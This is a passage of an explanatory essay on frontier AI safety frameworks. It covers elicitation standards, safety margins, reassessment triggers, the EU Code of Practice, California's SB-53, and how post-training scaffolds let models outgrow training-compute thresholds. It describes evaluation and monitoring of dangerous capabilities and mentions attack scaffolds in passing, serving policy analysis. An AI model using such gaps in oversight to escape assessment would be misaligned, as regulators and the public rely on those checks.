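| Anthropic, October 2024 | Match the effort expected from attackers | Informal estimates | After a fourfold rise or six months of post-training improvements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No set amount | No set size | Risk Report every three to six months |
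| OpenAI, April 2025 | Best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Results treated as a lower bound | After significant changes |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Results treated as a lower bound | "Appropriate", with no set size | At any stage, including after release |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its older policy in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The company said it was also applying tougher safeguards when it scales up post-training, the stage that produced many of the largest gains described earlier.

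Google DeepMind's policy changed in a similar way to Anthropic's. In May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025, it replaced that schedule with early-warning tests, designed to raise an alert if a model might reach a danger level before the next round of testing. Meta's February 2025 framework was closer to OpenAI's. It planned to prepare the model for testing with the tools and scaffolds that an attacker might use, and to consider whether automated AI research could lead to further improvements.

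*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The weakest area was risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. Even a company that copied the best practice in this area would have scored only 39%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and a margin can't be measured without that limit. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. They also point out that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even if a model's own abilities haven't changed.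 The scores are based on written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they predate the 2026 changes.

### European and Californian law

These policies now have some legal force. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers most of the responses described here:

- **Elicitation:** signatories have to use state-of-the-art methods and match what realistic attackers could achieve, for example by adjusting the scaffold, tools and inference compute.
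- **Margins:** they have to allow for improvements after the assessment and for the chance that their tests missed something.
- **Updates:** they have to revise their report to the EU's AI Office if a model's abilities change materially through further training, new tools or more inference compute. For their most capable models on the market, they have to update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

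The Code fits the argument about fixed models better than the companies' own policies do, since it treats new tools and larger inference budgets as possible reasons for a new assessment. But it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Under OpenAI's May 2026 policy, the company records the foreseeable conditions that would undermine its case for releasing a model. A company could use this practice to name in advance a specific scaffold result that would trigger a new assessment.

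California's law, SB-53, depends more on what each company chooses to write. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. It is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate", so the law could discourage precise promises about margins.

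### What training-compute thresholds miss

Both laws use training computation to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, including computation the developer uses for later fine-tuning.

Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold. Somebody then builds a scaffold that improves the model as much as using five times the training computation would have. On the tasks where the scaffold helps, the model now performs like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold. But the scaffold added no training computation, so the model's total is still 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

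Further training hardly changes the count. Most of the enhancements in the 2023 survey used less than 1% of the original training computation, which here would add less than 8 × 10²² FLOP. EU guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. A modification that uses 1% is more than thirty times below that threshold, however much it improves the model.

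Training computation is still a useful first filter. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, regulators can check the figure against chip and electricity use, and the thresholds spare thousands of small companies from expensive assessments. But it is a mistake to treat a model below the threshold as permanently safe. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate such a model as posing systemic risk, based on factors that include the tools the model can use.

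Rules on deployment could cover more of the gap. A regulator could require a new assessment when a company gives a model access to payments or laboratory equipment, greatly raises its inference budget, or opens it to many more users. It could also impose duties on companies that sell powerful scaffolds. Such rules would apply to the system people actually use, but they would affect many more businesses than training rules do. They would also miss anyone who runs a private copy of a model.

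Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could notice changes between formal assessments. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive included such evaluators among five principles he proposed for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic has already begun working with some outside evaluators. They could test old models with new scaffolds as well as examine new models, but only if someone gives them that task.

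### The cost of waiting

The drawback of a margin is that developers have to take precautions earlier. With a sixfold margin, a developer has to treat a model as dangerous when it reaches a sixth of the danger level. The computation used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, so this margin moves the precautions about 13 months earlier. The 486-fold margin for published weights would move them almost four years earlier.

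The precautions may be only tighter filters and closer monitoring for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model they may mean not releasing it at all. Researchers and small companies would then lose access to models that might never have caused serious harm, and defenders would lose tools for finding and fixing security flaws.

Companies have recently accepted delays of this kind. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model and acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Like a halt in training, such a pause doesn't stop people from improving scaffolds for existing models.

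Competition makes large margins hard to keep. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. A careful developer's margin also protects the public less if another company publishes a similar model with no margin.

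If gains continue at any steady rate, even a 200,000-fold margin will eventually run out, and the formula above gives the date. A margin's value depends on whether people use the time it provides to retest the model and strengthen defences.

### What remains possible once weights are public

A developer can rely less on guesses about later improvement by offering a model only as a hosted service at first. A year of use would show how quickly outside scaffolds improve the model, while the developer could still restrict access. If the gains level off well below the danger level, the developer could publish the weights with a smaller safety margin. This approach delays the release of the weights, and it reveals less about what people could do by retraining them.

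After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still test them with each major new scaffold. If it finds a new danger, it can warn governments and likely targets before attackers discover the same thing. It can also keep the next model's weights private.

Other companies also have some control. The largest open-weight models need dozens of specialised chips, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can monitor customers and refuse dangerous requests. Code-sharing websites can remove a scaffold built for attacks. The Claude Code leak suggests that copies would survive, but removal could still slow the spread while defenders fix the weaknesses the scaffold exploits. These measures work least well against a capable group with its own chips, where the remaining protection is the security of the group's targets.
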